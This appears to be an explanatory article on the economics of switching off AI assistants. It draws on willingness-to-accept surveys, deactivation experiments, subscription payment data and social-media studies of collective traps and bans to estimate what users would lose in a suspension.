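# What abstinence experiments reveal about the cost of switching off AI assistants

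## What a switch-off is and how its cost can be measured

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. A switch-off is a period in which people who normally use an assistant go without it. It is an abstention if the user agrees to stop, usually for pay, and a suspension if a government, a company or a technical fault cuts off access. For example, Anthropic withdrew two Claude models in June 2026 on the orders of the US government.

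Since the late 2010s, economists and psychologists have paid people to give up Facebook, Instagram or mobile internet, and since 2026 they have done the same with AI assistants. They recorded what participants wanted in return and how they fared. Other researchers have withdrawn AI tools from workers or studied bans and outages. No researcher has switched off AI assistants for a whole country. How far studies of smaller losses predict the public's reaction to a suspension depends on who loses what, for how long, and how cost is defined.

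### Who uses assistants, and for what

ChatGPT has by far the most users of any AI assistant. In 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer product at OpenAI, said it had 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. The other half would lose nothing directly if chatbots vanished, and roughly seven in ten of these non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

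Estimates of AI use at work vary with the question. In the same survey, 38% of employed adults reported using chatbots for tasks at work. The figure for May was 45.2% in a national survey series whose questions cover generative AI more broadly (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Gallup asked workers about AI in their jobs and found that 52% used it in the second quarter, with 15% using it daily (Semafor, 2026, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*).

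These shares overstate how much work depends on the tools. In the series that Nordqvist describes, generative AI accounts for 6.3% of all work hours and saves time equal to 2.2% of them. In a 40-hour week, that is 53 minutes per worker, or a little under two hours per worker who uses the tools, if users and non-users work similar hours. The estimate is based on a survey, not measured output, but it gives a rough first indication that the average worker would lose about ten minutes a day in a suspension, with the loss spread very unevenly.

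OpenAI has a language model classify a million consumer messages a month, and Rijo (2026) examined the results in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. In September 2026, practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, health questions) made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, maths and data 4.6%. Only 32.2% of requests related to work, down from 51.6% in July 2024. Some of the missing work has probably moved to business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out.

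OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and that outside work they most often ask for information. Americans' work requests most often concern making decisions (21.6%), according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Only one adult in ten told Gottfried and colleagues that they used AI for emotional support.

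### Scope, length and who decides

A switch-off can remove one model, everything from one provider, or all assistants. If a single model goes, its users can switch to another from the same company. If a provider goes, they must turn to a rival and leave behind their saved conversations and whatever they had built around the old product. Many already use more than one assistant. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Claude. The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116% of adults, although only about half of adults use any, so the average user has more than two. If every assistant goes, people are left with search engines, colleagues and their own effort, plus any models they already run on their own computers.

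Scope also includes how many people lose access. Someone abstaining alone can ask a colleague to put a question to the assistant, which isn't possible when a nationwide suspension cuts off the colleague too.

The cost of a switch-off need not grow in proportion to its length. People can get through an outage of a few hours by postponing things. Over several weeks they find substitutes, go back to old routines or fall behind. An indefinite suspension also affects whom a firm hires and what a student bothers to learn. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about giving up AI tools for a month. They note that the payment for a year might exceed twelve times the monthly figure. It might also be less if people adapt.

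Switch-offs also differ in who orders them: the user, an employer, the company that runs the assistant, or a state. Even when the time without the assistant is the same, who orders the switch-off determines whether the person consented, whether anybody compensates them, whom they blame, and how easily they can get around the block. For example, an employee whose firm bars an assistant may still be able to use it on a phone.

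Most trials of giving up a service are voluntary and involve only a small share of its users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked access to more than thirty assistants for two weeks for ChatGPT users who had agreed to this in exchange for payment. Everybody around them carried on as before. A government-ordered suspension of the same scope and length would differ in who made the decision and how many people it affected.

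### Four meanings of cost

The cost of a switch-off can mean the payment people demand for going without the assistant, or the change in how they feel, which may be for the better. It can also mean the output they lose, such as a letter they don't write or code they deliver a day late, or the resistance the switch-off provokes, including complaints, cancelled subscriptions, workarounds and votes.

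These measures can easily give different results. Someone might refuse $100 to give up an assistant for a month, then lose it anyway and report a better month than usual. An employee might get 10% less done and feel no different, because the employer bears the loss. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who abstained for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group and worked about as many hours, though they may have achieved less in that time. Yet the researchers had offered them $40 a week to stop, and presumably few would have done it for nothing.

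People's tolerance of a suspension, meaning their readiness to live with it without evading or fighting it, is different from how much they lose. Someone may lose a lot but accept it because the reason seems sound. Gottfried and colleagues found that about two-thirds of US adults think AI is advancing too fast; since about half use chatbots, at least one adult in six or so must use them and also think so. Others may object on principle to a government deciding which software they may open, even if they lose almost nothing. Resistance is also an unreliable measure of tolerance, because a week without any can mean that people accept the suspension or that they have all moved to a rival product.

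### Putting a price on access

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up a service for a stated time. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a free assistant to draft letters to clients. She would go without it for a month for $30 but not for $29, so her WTA is $30. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something. If the bookkeeper had no assistant, she might pay at most $12 for a month's use of one.

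People commonly demand more to give something up than they would pay for it. Their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand, and they tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use willingness to accept (WTA), the least people would take to give something up, because their respondents already have the tools. The same reasoning applies to a suspension, which takes away something people have.

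Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a service beyond what they pay for it. The bookkeeper pays nothing, so her surplus for the month is the full $30. If she paid $20 for a subscription to the same service, it would be $10. Economists estimate a national total by multiplying an average by the number of users, and the result can depend heavily on which average they use. Suppose three users have WTAs of $2, $5 and $200. The mean is $69, while the median, the middle value, is $5. The mean is the right figure for calculating the total loss, though the median better indicates how many people would barely mind losing the service.

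Talk is cheap in a survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each respondent whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500, and nobody had to go through with it. In an incentivised choice the answer may really take effect, which gives people a reason to state their true price. The standard method bears the names of Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who published it in 1964. It runs as follows:

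1. The participant names the smallest payment she would accept. The bookkeeper names $30.
2. A computer draws an offer at random, say between $0 and $100. Her answer has no influence on the draw.
3. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gives up the service and receives the offer. On a draw of $45 she gets $45, not $30.
4. If the offer is lower than her figure, she keeps the service and gets nothing.

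The figure she states determines whether the deal goes through, but not how much she receives. If her true value is $30 and she names $50 to bargain for more, the outcome changes only when the draw lands between $30 and $50. At $40, for example, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she names $10 instead, a draw of $20 obliges her to give up something worth $30 to her for $20. If *v* is her true value, *s* the figure she states and *p* the draw, she gains *p* − *v* when *p* ≥ *s* and zero otherwise. By setting *s* = *v*, she makes every deal that benefits her and none that harms her, so no other figure can do better.

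The method fails with participants who treat the question as the start of a negotiation, and researchers must be able to check that people who took the money really stayed away. To save money, researchers often carry out the choice for only a few randomly chosen participants. The incentive remains as long as every participant has a chance of being picked.

### Measuring what changes

A price measures only what people expect to lose. To measure how people fare without a service, researchers run deactivation experiments, randomised trials in which they pay some users to abstain and compare them with users who do not abstain or who abstain only briefly.

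Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If a coin toss decides whether each of 200 students goes a month without an assistant or keeps using one, lonely and overworked students will be spread about evenly across the two groups. A clear difference at the end then probably comes from the missing assistant. If the students chose their own group, those with a light workload that term would be more likely to volunteer to abstain, and their good mood would be mistaken for an effect of abstaining. Zhao and colleagues had their comparison group abstain for one day instead of not at all, to keep drop-out similar in the two groups and to discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers hoped for.

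Researchers usually report effects on feelings in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores typically vary between people. If the SD on a loneliness questionnaire is 10 points and abstainers end up 1 point lower on average than the comparison group, the effect is −0.1 SD, which is also what Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness. With an effect this small, and scores that follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen abstainer would be less lonely than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

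Selection distorts a study's results when the people who join or stay differ from those who do not. If a study offered $50 for a month without an assistant, a retired teacher who opens hers twice a week might sign up, while a freelance programmer who would lose a client would not. The researchers would then conclude that a month without an assistant costs very little. The real trials have this problem too. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 1,250 met the criteria, which included willingness to abstain for $40 a week, and 625 took part. Random assignment keeps the comparison among those 625 fair, but the trial excluded people who wanted more money, and a suspension would affect them too.

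### Why evidence from social media comes into it

Trials with AI assistants are few and recent, so much of the evidence comes from studies of social media, where researchers faced the same difficulties earlier. Most users pay little or nothing, so revenue is a poor guide to value. Heavy and light users also differ in ways that make simple comparisons unreliable. Giving the product to non-users does not solve this problem because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, such a trial shows effects only on new adopters, and non-users are becoming scarcer. They took their one-day comparison group from earlier research on Facebook and Instagram.

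The biggest difference between AI assistants and social media is that assistants do work tasks. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of participants gave productivity as their most frequent purpose. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work. Few people use social media to do such tasks, so social media trials are informative about mood and habit but nearly useless for measuring lost output.

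Assistants are also close substitutes for one another. The respondents of Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 2.6 products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ measurably in the value they put on access. There is less evidence on actual switching. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, found that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT in the following month, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. This finding doesn't show what they would do if ChatGPT became unavailable, but they would already have a replacement installed.

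Finally, an assistant's usefulness depends less than a social network's on whether one's friends use it. Someone who stops using Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who stay, and part of that loss would disappear if they all stopped together. ChatGPT drafts the same letter whether or not one's friends have accounts, so what one person loses by abstaining alone should be closer to what each person would lose if everyone stopped. Competition at work weakens that argument, since a worker who abstains alone has to keep up with colleagues who still have the tool.

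## The price people put on a month without the service

When a product has a price, economists can work out its value to buyers from what they purchase. *How much is social media worth?*, a study that paid people to stop using Facebook, gives the example of eBay, whose users in 2003 gained a median of $4 per transaction beyond what they paid, or $7 billion in total. This method doesn't work for a free service, because someone who would pay $100 a month for it and someone who would barely miss it both get it for nothing. In choice experiments, researchers instead offer people money to go without the service, vary the sum, and see how many accept.

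### Search engines, email, maps and Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, measured how much money people would need to give up a range of digital products. In some of their experiments, participants received real money only if they gave up the product for a set period. The median Facebook user needed about $48 to stay away for a month.

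The researchers used hypothetical questions to value whole categories of product, and the sums were far larger. MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers worked, lists the median values for a year's loss as $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. An earlier draft put streaming video at about $1,100, according to Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018). The economist writing there found the search figure "hard to believe" and said digital maps were worth close to nothing to him, mostly because he didn't know how to use them.

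Readers can reasonably doubt the search figure, since it is more than a third of a year's pay for someone earning $50,000, and no respondent had to give up search to prove they meant it. But respondents were also asked about a drastic loss. Some people could lose their jobs if they had no search engine for a year, whereas most would switch to Bing if they lost only Google. A price for a whole category can't be divided into prices for the individual products in it, which matters for AI assistants too.

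### A month without AI tools

In 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to AI. They recruited American adults through Prolific, an online survey panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 respondents from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. In the March group, 44% used the tools regularly, 41% used them occasionally, and 15% had tried them only once or twice.

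Each respondent saw one offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to go without the service for a month "starting tomorrow morning". The short notice makes the question a fairly good match for a sudden suspension. With only one offer, respondents could not hold out for a better one or compare the sum with an earlier one. But a single yes or no reveals very little about any one person, since a respondent who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. The researchers can estimate how prices spread across users only by comparing groups who saw different offers.

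The estimated mean payment people would accept to go a month without the service rose from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026, and the median rose from about $3 to about $11. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was 52 cents.

Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for roughly the price of a sandwich, but the mean asking price is more than ten times as high. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the curve that produces both numbers.

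### The demand curve, worked through

Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that acceptance follows a logit curve, an S-shaped function that keeps every predicted share between 0 and 1. If *p* is the offer in dollars,

share who accept = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, α sets the general level of acceptance and β, the slope, sets how fast acceptance rises with the money. At the median price, *M*, exactly half accept, which requires α + β ln *M* = 0. Substituting this into the formula removes α:

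share who accept = 1 / (1 + (*M* / *p*)^β)

The researchers' results table gives *M* as $11.48 for 2026, so only β is still unknown. Mean WTA determines β, because it equals the area under the curve of refusals. That area is the sum, for each dollar from zero upwards, of the share of users who would still refuse at that price. The three users with prices of $2, $5 and $200, whose mean was $69, show why this works. All three refuse through the first $2, which adds $2. Two in three refuse through the next $3, which adds another $2, and one in three refuses through the remaining $195, which adds $65. The total is again $69.

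Brynjolfsson and colleagues stop adding at $500, their highest offer. With *M* at $11.48, a slope of 0.3 gives a mean of about $153 and a slope of 0.5 gives about $105. A slope of 0.41 reproduces the published $124.50 to within a dollar, and puts α at almost exactly −1. At an offer of $100, for example, *M* / *p* is 0.115, which raised to the power 0.41 is 0.41, and 1 / 1.41 is 0.71. The rest of the curve follows in the same way:

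| Offer for one month | Would accept | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 27% | 73% |
| $10 | 49% | 51% |
| $20 | 56% | 44% |
| $40 | 63% | 37% |
| $100 | 71% | 29% |
| $200 | 76% | 24% |
| $500 | 82% | 18% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report from their regression that acceptance rises by 8.7 percentage points on average when ln *p* goes up by one, which means multiplying the offer by about 2.7. The reconstructed curve above gives 8.5 points across their seven offers, close to their estimate.

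More than a quarter of users would go without AI for a month for $1, and nearly a fifth wouldn't do it for $500. Acceptance rises slowly between those amounts, with each doubling of the offer persuading at most about another 7% of users. If a government suspended AI for a month and paid every user $100, the payment would be enough for most of them but too little for 29%.

The median is also sensitive to small shifts in acceptance, because the share of people accepting an offer changes little with price near the middle. If that share were five percentage points lower at each price there, the median would rise from $11.48 to nearly $19. With about 270 people answering at each price, chance alone can produce a shift of that size. The rise since 2025 is probably real, because the mean rose too, but the data can't reliably show whether the median tripled or quintupled.

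### The people who refuse $500

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents rejected the $500 offer. Only about one respondent in seven saw that offer, so the 12% must be a share of those who did. That would be about 33 of 273 people if the seven offers went to equal-sized groups.

Those 33 refusers account for about half of the average. Capping the calculation at $500 treats each of them as having a price of $500, so at 12% of users they contribute $60 to the mean of $124.50. If their true price were $1,000 each, the mean would be around $185.

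The fitted curve has 18% of respondents refusing $500, but only 12% did, so it probably overstates resistance at high prices somewhat. Replacing the curve above $200 with a straight line from its 24% at that price to the observed 12% at $500 would lower the mean by about $7. The choice of cap matters much more. Extending the same curve to $1,000 raises the mean from about $125 to about $200, even though the respondents' answers are unchanged. With no cap, the curve has no finite mean, because with a slope below 1 the share of refusers shrinks too slowly for the sum to converge.

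Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative, and it is if the people who refused meant their answers. But the cap also makes the $124.50 figure depend partly on the highest amount the researchers asked about. The share of users who would accept $100 depends much less on that choice, and is a better guide to how many people would find a suspension hard.

Frequency of use is the best predictor of the price a person sets. The median price was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent users, after allowing for other characteristics. Using AI for work added $9.10, and men's prices were $9.40 higher than women's. Older users wanted more than younger ones. A paid subscription added only $2.90 after adjusting for frequency and work use, and a college degree made no measurable difference.

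### From one user to the country

Brynjolfsson and colleagues base their national figure on 115.33 million generative AI users, which is 56% of the 206.29 million Americans aged 18 to 64. At $124.50 each, a month without AI tools would cost these users $14.4 billion. Over twelve months, that comes to the $172.3 billion a year they report, up from $116.2 billion in 2025. The count excludes users over 64, which lowers the total.

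They compare the annual surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, so by their numbers one month is worth as much to American users as consumers worldwide paid in a year. The revenue estimate already looks low, because OpenAI alone has about 50 million subscribers, according to New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), and they would bring in $12 billion a year if they all paid $20 a month. The surplus would still be many times larger than a corrected revenue figure.

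The paper reports some figures inconsistently. It gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in a table and $3.40 in the text, but twice as $2.27. Its claim that the median rose fivefold depends on the lower figure; from $3.39 to $11.48, the increase is a little over threefold. Both versions of the 2025 median are interpolations, because the researchers offered no amounts between $1 and $10, and the curve is so flat that the two are only about four percentage points of respondents apart. The conclusion also puts growth in users at 21%, but the increase from 98.78 million to 115.33 million is 17%, which is consistent with the surplus totals.

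None of this changes the $14.4 billion figure much, but it is still a sum of the prices people name for giving up the tools on their own.

### Few users pay, and what that shows

Bank and card records give a very different picture of what AI is worth to people. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined the card transactions of 174 million US consumers and found that about 2.9% paid for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that around 3% of households that bank with Bank of America paid for AI. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites data from another bank, PNC, showing that about 2% paid, most of them $20.

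If a little over half of adults use AI, roughly one user in twenty pays for it. Yet on the curve above, 44% would refuse $20 to go without it for a month.

Part of the gap is the usual difference between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP), but much of it comes from the free versions. New England Public Media reported that in mid-2026 a free ChatGPT account allowed ten messages every five hours before OpenAI moved the user to a weaker model, while the $20 plan allowed up to 1,280 a day. Subscribers are paying for extra messages and better models. A translator might want $60 to give up all AI tools for a month but not pay $20 for a subscription, because the paid version is worth only $5 more to her than the free one.

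Measuring what people would pay for access to any AI assistant would require a world without free ones, which is hard to arrange. *PRISM-X* (2026) had participants talk to four assistants and name the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The bids had real consequences, because the researchers then picked one assistant at random and let anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it buy the subscription at that cost. This gave participants a reason to bid honestly, but they could still open a free chatbot in another window, so even an honest bid measures only an assistant's advantage over the free ones.

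The payment records expose a different weakness in the survey. A quarter of the 1,908 respondents had a paid subscription, counting those whose employer paid. Other surveys find similar shares. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 32% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan and that about four in five of those paid for it themselves. About one user in four was therefore paying out of pocket, while card data imply one in twenty. Card data may miss some subscriptions, such as those billed through an app store, but they would have to miss a lot to account for the gap. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a share in between, with 11.4% of AI users among Middlebury College students paying.

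The most likely explanation is that people who answer online surveys for money are keener users of AI than most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but say they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from an outside source. That corrects the user count but not how heavily each person uses the tools, which best predicts the price they put on a month without them. The $14.4 billion estimate may well be too high for this reason, even though the cap and the absence of people over 64 push it down.

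### Would people act on their answers?

The hypothetical answers in the AI survey can be wrong in either direction. People may accept because they underestimate how often they use the tool, or refuse because they dislike the question.

Economists call the second kind protest answers. A respondent might refuse because they distrust the offer or resent the idea of being bought off, but the calculation would still treat their answer as a price of at least $500. If half of the 12% who refused that sum were protesting, and their real prices were similar to those of people who didn't refuse, the mean would fall from $124.50 to about $100, while the median would hardly change.

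Some answers to a small survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) seem to be protests in the opposite direction. The researchers asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise, which is $5 on a $20 plan. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would downgrade and 20.3% would switch to a competitor. The remaining 14.5%, ten people, said they would stop using AI tools entirely. Most of those ten were probably expressing annoyance, since they could use free versions of ChatGPT and its rivals instead. A public poll about a suspension is likely to draw similar answers.

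Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the objection that their survey answers are only hypothetical. They argue that respondents were anonymous and so had little reason to play down their use of AI. They add that any bias probably affected both waves, which makes the rise in valuations from 2025 to 2026 more trustworthy than the valuation in either year. The second argument is fair, but the cost of a suspension depends on the valuation itself rather than on its rise.

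The best evidence that prices from such experiments are meaningful comes from Facebook. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, reports an experiment that Facebook's owner, Meta, ran on its users in 13 countries in spring 2022. Several of the researchers worked at Meta. Each user saw one offer of between $5 and $100 to close their account for a month, and those who accepted had an unstated chance of actually being paid to do it. Meta could see who stayed off Facebook. Among the 53,083 people who answered, the median price was about $31.

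The median American would want $49 to give up Facebook for a month, about four times what the median AI user wants to give up every AI tool. The $49 is almost the same as the $48 found in the 2019 study, though other researchers have found higher figures, up to $100 in a 2018 deactivation experiment. People who spent more time on Facebook also wanted more money, as we would expect if the answers reflect real value.

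Most people did not follow through, however. Meta emailed 381 people who had accepted the offer in the survey, and only 170 took it up. Of those, 113 stayed off for the month and were paid. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) concluded more confidently that the prices reflected real preferences, because the later activity of people who had deactivated differed from that of other respondents by only 0.2 percentage points. That comparison is weak support, since whether people return to Facebook is little guide to what they would have charged to leave.

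The later version is more careful, noting that some users may never have seen the email, that deactivation takes several steps, and that some people may have named too low a price. The $31 figure is right if unread emails account for most of the losses, but too low if second thoughts do. In that case, the true figure would also be higher for the many people who told the AI survey that they would give up their tools for $10 or $20.

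### A month, a year, one assistant or all of them

The $172 billion is the loss from one month without AI multiplied by twelve, which may not equal the loss from a year without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't ask about a year, whereas the 2019 figure for search engines, $17,530, came from a question about a full year. Dividing that figure by twelve gives $1,461 a month, about 127 times the median for AI tools, but the comparison is inexact because the questions covered different periods. Some of the difference is probably real, since a person who loses AI tools can still search the web, while someone with neither search engines nor chatbots has very little to fall back on.

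The monthly figure is also a poor guide to shorter suspensions. Dividing $14.4 billion by 30 gives $480 million a day, but the loss from a one-day outage depends on when it happens. Somebody may lose a client if it falls on the morning of a deadline, while most people lose nothing if it falls on a Sunday.

Whether people lose one assistant or all of them makes a larger difference. Egan and colleagues modeled demand using their card data and found that consumers have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall, and treat the services as increasingly close substitutes. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still with the same provider after a year, and switching rose when a company released a major new model. The survey found similar prices across assistants, which also suggests that people see them as substitutes.

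Someone who wants $30 to go without all AI tools for a month might give up ChatGPT alone for $5 if she finds Claude about equally good, since she would only have to spend an hour moving her notes. She would also give up Claude alone for $5. These two prices add up to $10, a third of what she would want for losing both. Prices for single products therefore understate the cost of a general suspension, and the $124.50 overstates the cost of losing one provider, probably by a wide margin for most people.

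Heavy users may be an exception. Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer who runs a nonprofit that tracks autonomous AI systems, says in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) that advanced users keep several subscriptions for their different strengths. If these users lost one assistant, the others would be poor substitutes. Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one service is common, but has become less so as each provider's models have become more capable.

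Some respondents in the AI survey may not have been pricing the loss of every AI tool. The paper's main text gives the question's wording as "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix has "any AI tool". Someone who read "any" as "one of them" would have named a price for losing a single product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that respondents may have forgotten the AI built into search results and customer service. A suspension that switched those off too would take away more than most respondents had in mind.

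## The price of a switch-off that applies to everyone

The $14.4 billion estimate for a month without AI tools adds up the payments people would want for giving them up alone. Part of that payment may be compensation for being left out while others keep using the tools, which nobody would need if the tools were switched off for everyone. Some people who would want payment to quit alone would even pay to have everyone quit, so using their price for quitting alone would count a universal switch-off as a loss to them when it would be a gain.

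### Two measures of what a product is worth

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, model this with two quantities. *X* is the share of other people who use a product. *u*(1, *X*) is a person's well-being in dollars when they use it too, and *u*(0, *X*) is their well-being when they don't. Zero is their well-being when nobody uses the product. Economists have usually assumed that a non-user's well-being stays at zero however many others join. Bursztyn and colleagues drop that assumption, since people may feel worse about not using the product when more of their friends use it.

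For someone who uses the product and pays a price *p*, there are then two measures of its value:

individual consumer surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p*

Individual consumer surplus compares using the product with being the one person without it, and it is what the usual willingness-to-accept question measures. Product market surplus compares using the product with a world where it doesn't exist. The difference between them is the well-being of a non-user:

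product market surplus = individual consumer surplus + *u*(0, *X*)

Suppose Maya uses a free app that all her friends use. The hours she spends on it leave her $10 a month worse off than if it had never existed, so *u*(1, *X*) is −$10. Being the only one without it would leave her $50 a month worse off. She would want $40 to quit alone, so a researcher who asked only about that would conclude that the app benefits her by $40. Her product market surplus is $40 − $50 = −$10, and she would pay up to $10 for nobody to have it.

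Maya chooses to use the product although she would be better off if nobody did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this kind of collective trap a product market trap. She can be in it without being addicted or mistaken about anything. But *u*(0, *X*) must be negative, because otherwise anyone who disliked the product's existence could simply stop using it.

*u*(0, *X*) can also be positive. An office worker might accept as little as $20 to give up her AI assistant because a colleague would still run occasional queries for her, which she values at $15. If the colleague loses access too, she loses $35, so the $20 price for quitting alone understates her loss from a switch-off that applies to everyone.

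### What students would give up to have everyone off

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the model in the summer of 2023 with students from 365 American universities. Their main samples contained 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps, along with 361 students who did not use TikTok or Instagram. Each user valued a four-week break from one app under three conditions:

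1. The user quits alone, and everyone else at the university carries on.
2. The researchers offer all participating students at the university money to quit, and the user decides whether to join them.
3. All participating students go off the app together, including the user.

A series of yes-or-no offers narrowed each answer to a $20 range. A student who wanted the joint break had to choose between everyone going off the app and receiving a sum of money while everyone stayed on. Turning down $20 meant the joint break was worth at least $20 to them. One randomly chosen student would decide for the whole university, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss. If the chosen student went back to the app early, the break would end for everyone.

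| Average value to users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Other students are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Everyone goes off together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

The *American Economic Review* published the final version under the same title (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025). A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), gives the same TikTok and Instagram averages as the 2024 draft.

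By the identity above, the average TikTok user would be $79 worse off if they alone lost the app for a month than if everyone on campus did. For Instagram, the figure is $53.

The TikTok result is solid within this sample, and 60% of users would give up money for a joint break. The Instagram result is weaker. Only 46% of its users would give up money, and the median user would want a small payment. The average is −$6, but individual answers vary so much that the margin of error is about $14 either way, so the true average could well be positive. Non-users of both apps would give up more money for a shutdown, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

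The researchers also asked students whether they would rather live in a world with or without each app. Only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% who would pay for a joint month-long break. Many apparently want a break from the app but don't want it gone for good, though the question about which world they preferred didn't involve money. Of the Instagram users who would prefer a world without Instagram, 76% said they stayed because they feared missing out. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40% gave that reason, and slightly smaller shares cited addiction and entertainment.

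Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about a suspension. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably value the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who declined preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who joined. The students also gave up money they might have won, which people usually mind less than paying out of pocket. And they knew that the researchers would compensate everyone else, which a government suspending a service might not do.

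The joint break never took place, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage that anywhere. They concede that their wording came close to deception. But the Instagram and Maps users put the chance of a break at about 45%, so most had some reason to answer carefully.

### Why map apps matter to the argument

Bursztyn and colleagues included map apps to check whether students simply dislike technology companies or phones. People don't feel left out when their friends use a map app. As expected, students still placed a positive value on Maps, on average, when everyone would lose it, and only 5% preferred a world without such apps.

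But the value of Maps still fell by two-thirds, from $49 to $17, which the model doesn't explain well. If anything, losing Maps should be worse when one's friends can't look up the route either. The researchers suggest that students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. The question format may also have contributed, since answers about the joint break could go down to about −$200, while answers about quitting alone stopped near zero. To test this, the researchers assigned the lowest possible value to everyone who had asked for no money to quit alone. The average for quitting alone remained positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

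That test doesn't show how much of the $32 fall for Maps comes from the method. If all of it did, and the method lowered the other apps' values by as much, the corrected values for a joint break would still be positive, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. This correction is probably too large, since a dislike of seeing friends on their phones is a real reason to want everyone off. The safer conclusion is that the price for quitting alone greatly overstates what students would lose in a joint break. It is less certain that the average student would gain from one.

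### Substitutes when TikTok faced a ban

The threat of a real TikTok ban let researchers avoid the doubtful campus-wide break. A US law was due to ban the app on 19 January 2025, and nobody knew whether the Supreme Court would stop it. For *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 between 6 and 9 January. On average, these users put the chance of a ban at 46%.

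The researchers asked each user for the smallest payment they would take to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks, first if TikTok stayed available, then if they alone had to leave TikTok, and also if the ban went ahead. An app is a substitute for TikTok if it becomes more valuable once TikTok is gone. The researchers did not ask what a world without TikTok was worth. One respondent in ten could be picked to carry out the choice that matched what happened to TikTok.

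| Rise in the average price of giving up | User alone loses TikTok | Everyone loses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $7 | $21 |
| YouTube | $11 | $23 |
| Snapchat | $0 | $8 |

Snapchat, which people mainly use to message friends, becomes a replacement for TikTok only if their friends have to quit TikTok too. Respondents also expected to spend more time on other social apps, and less on activities such as phone games and meditation, under a ban than if they quit alone. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave a social network may therefore overstate how much a general ban would push people offline.

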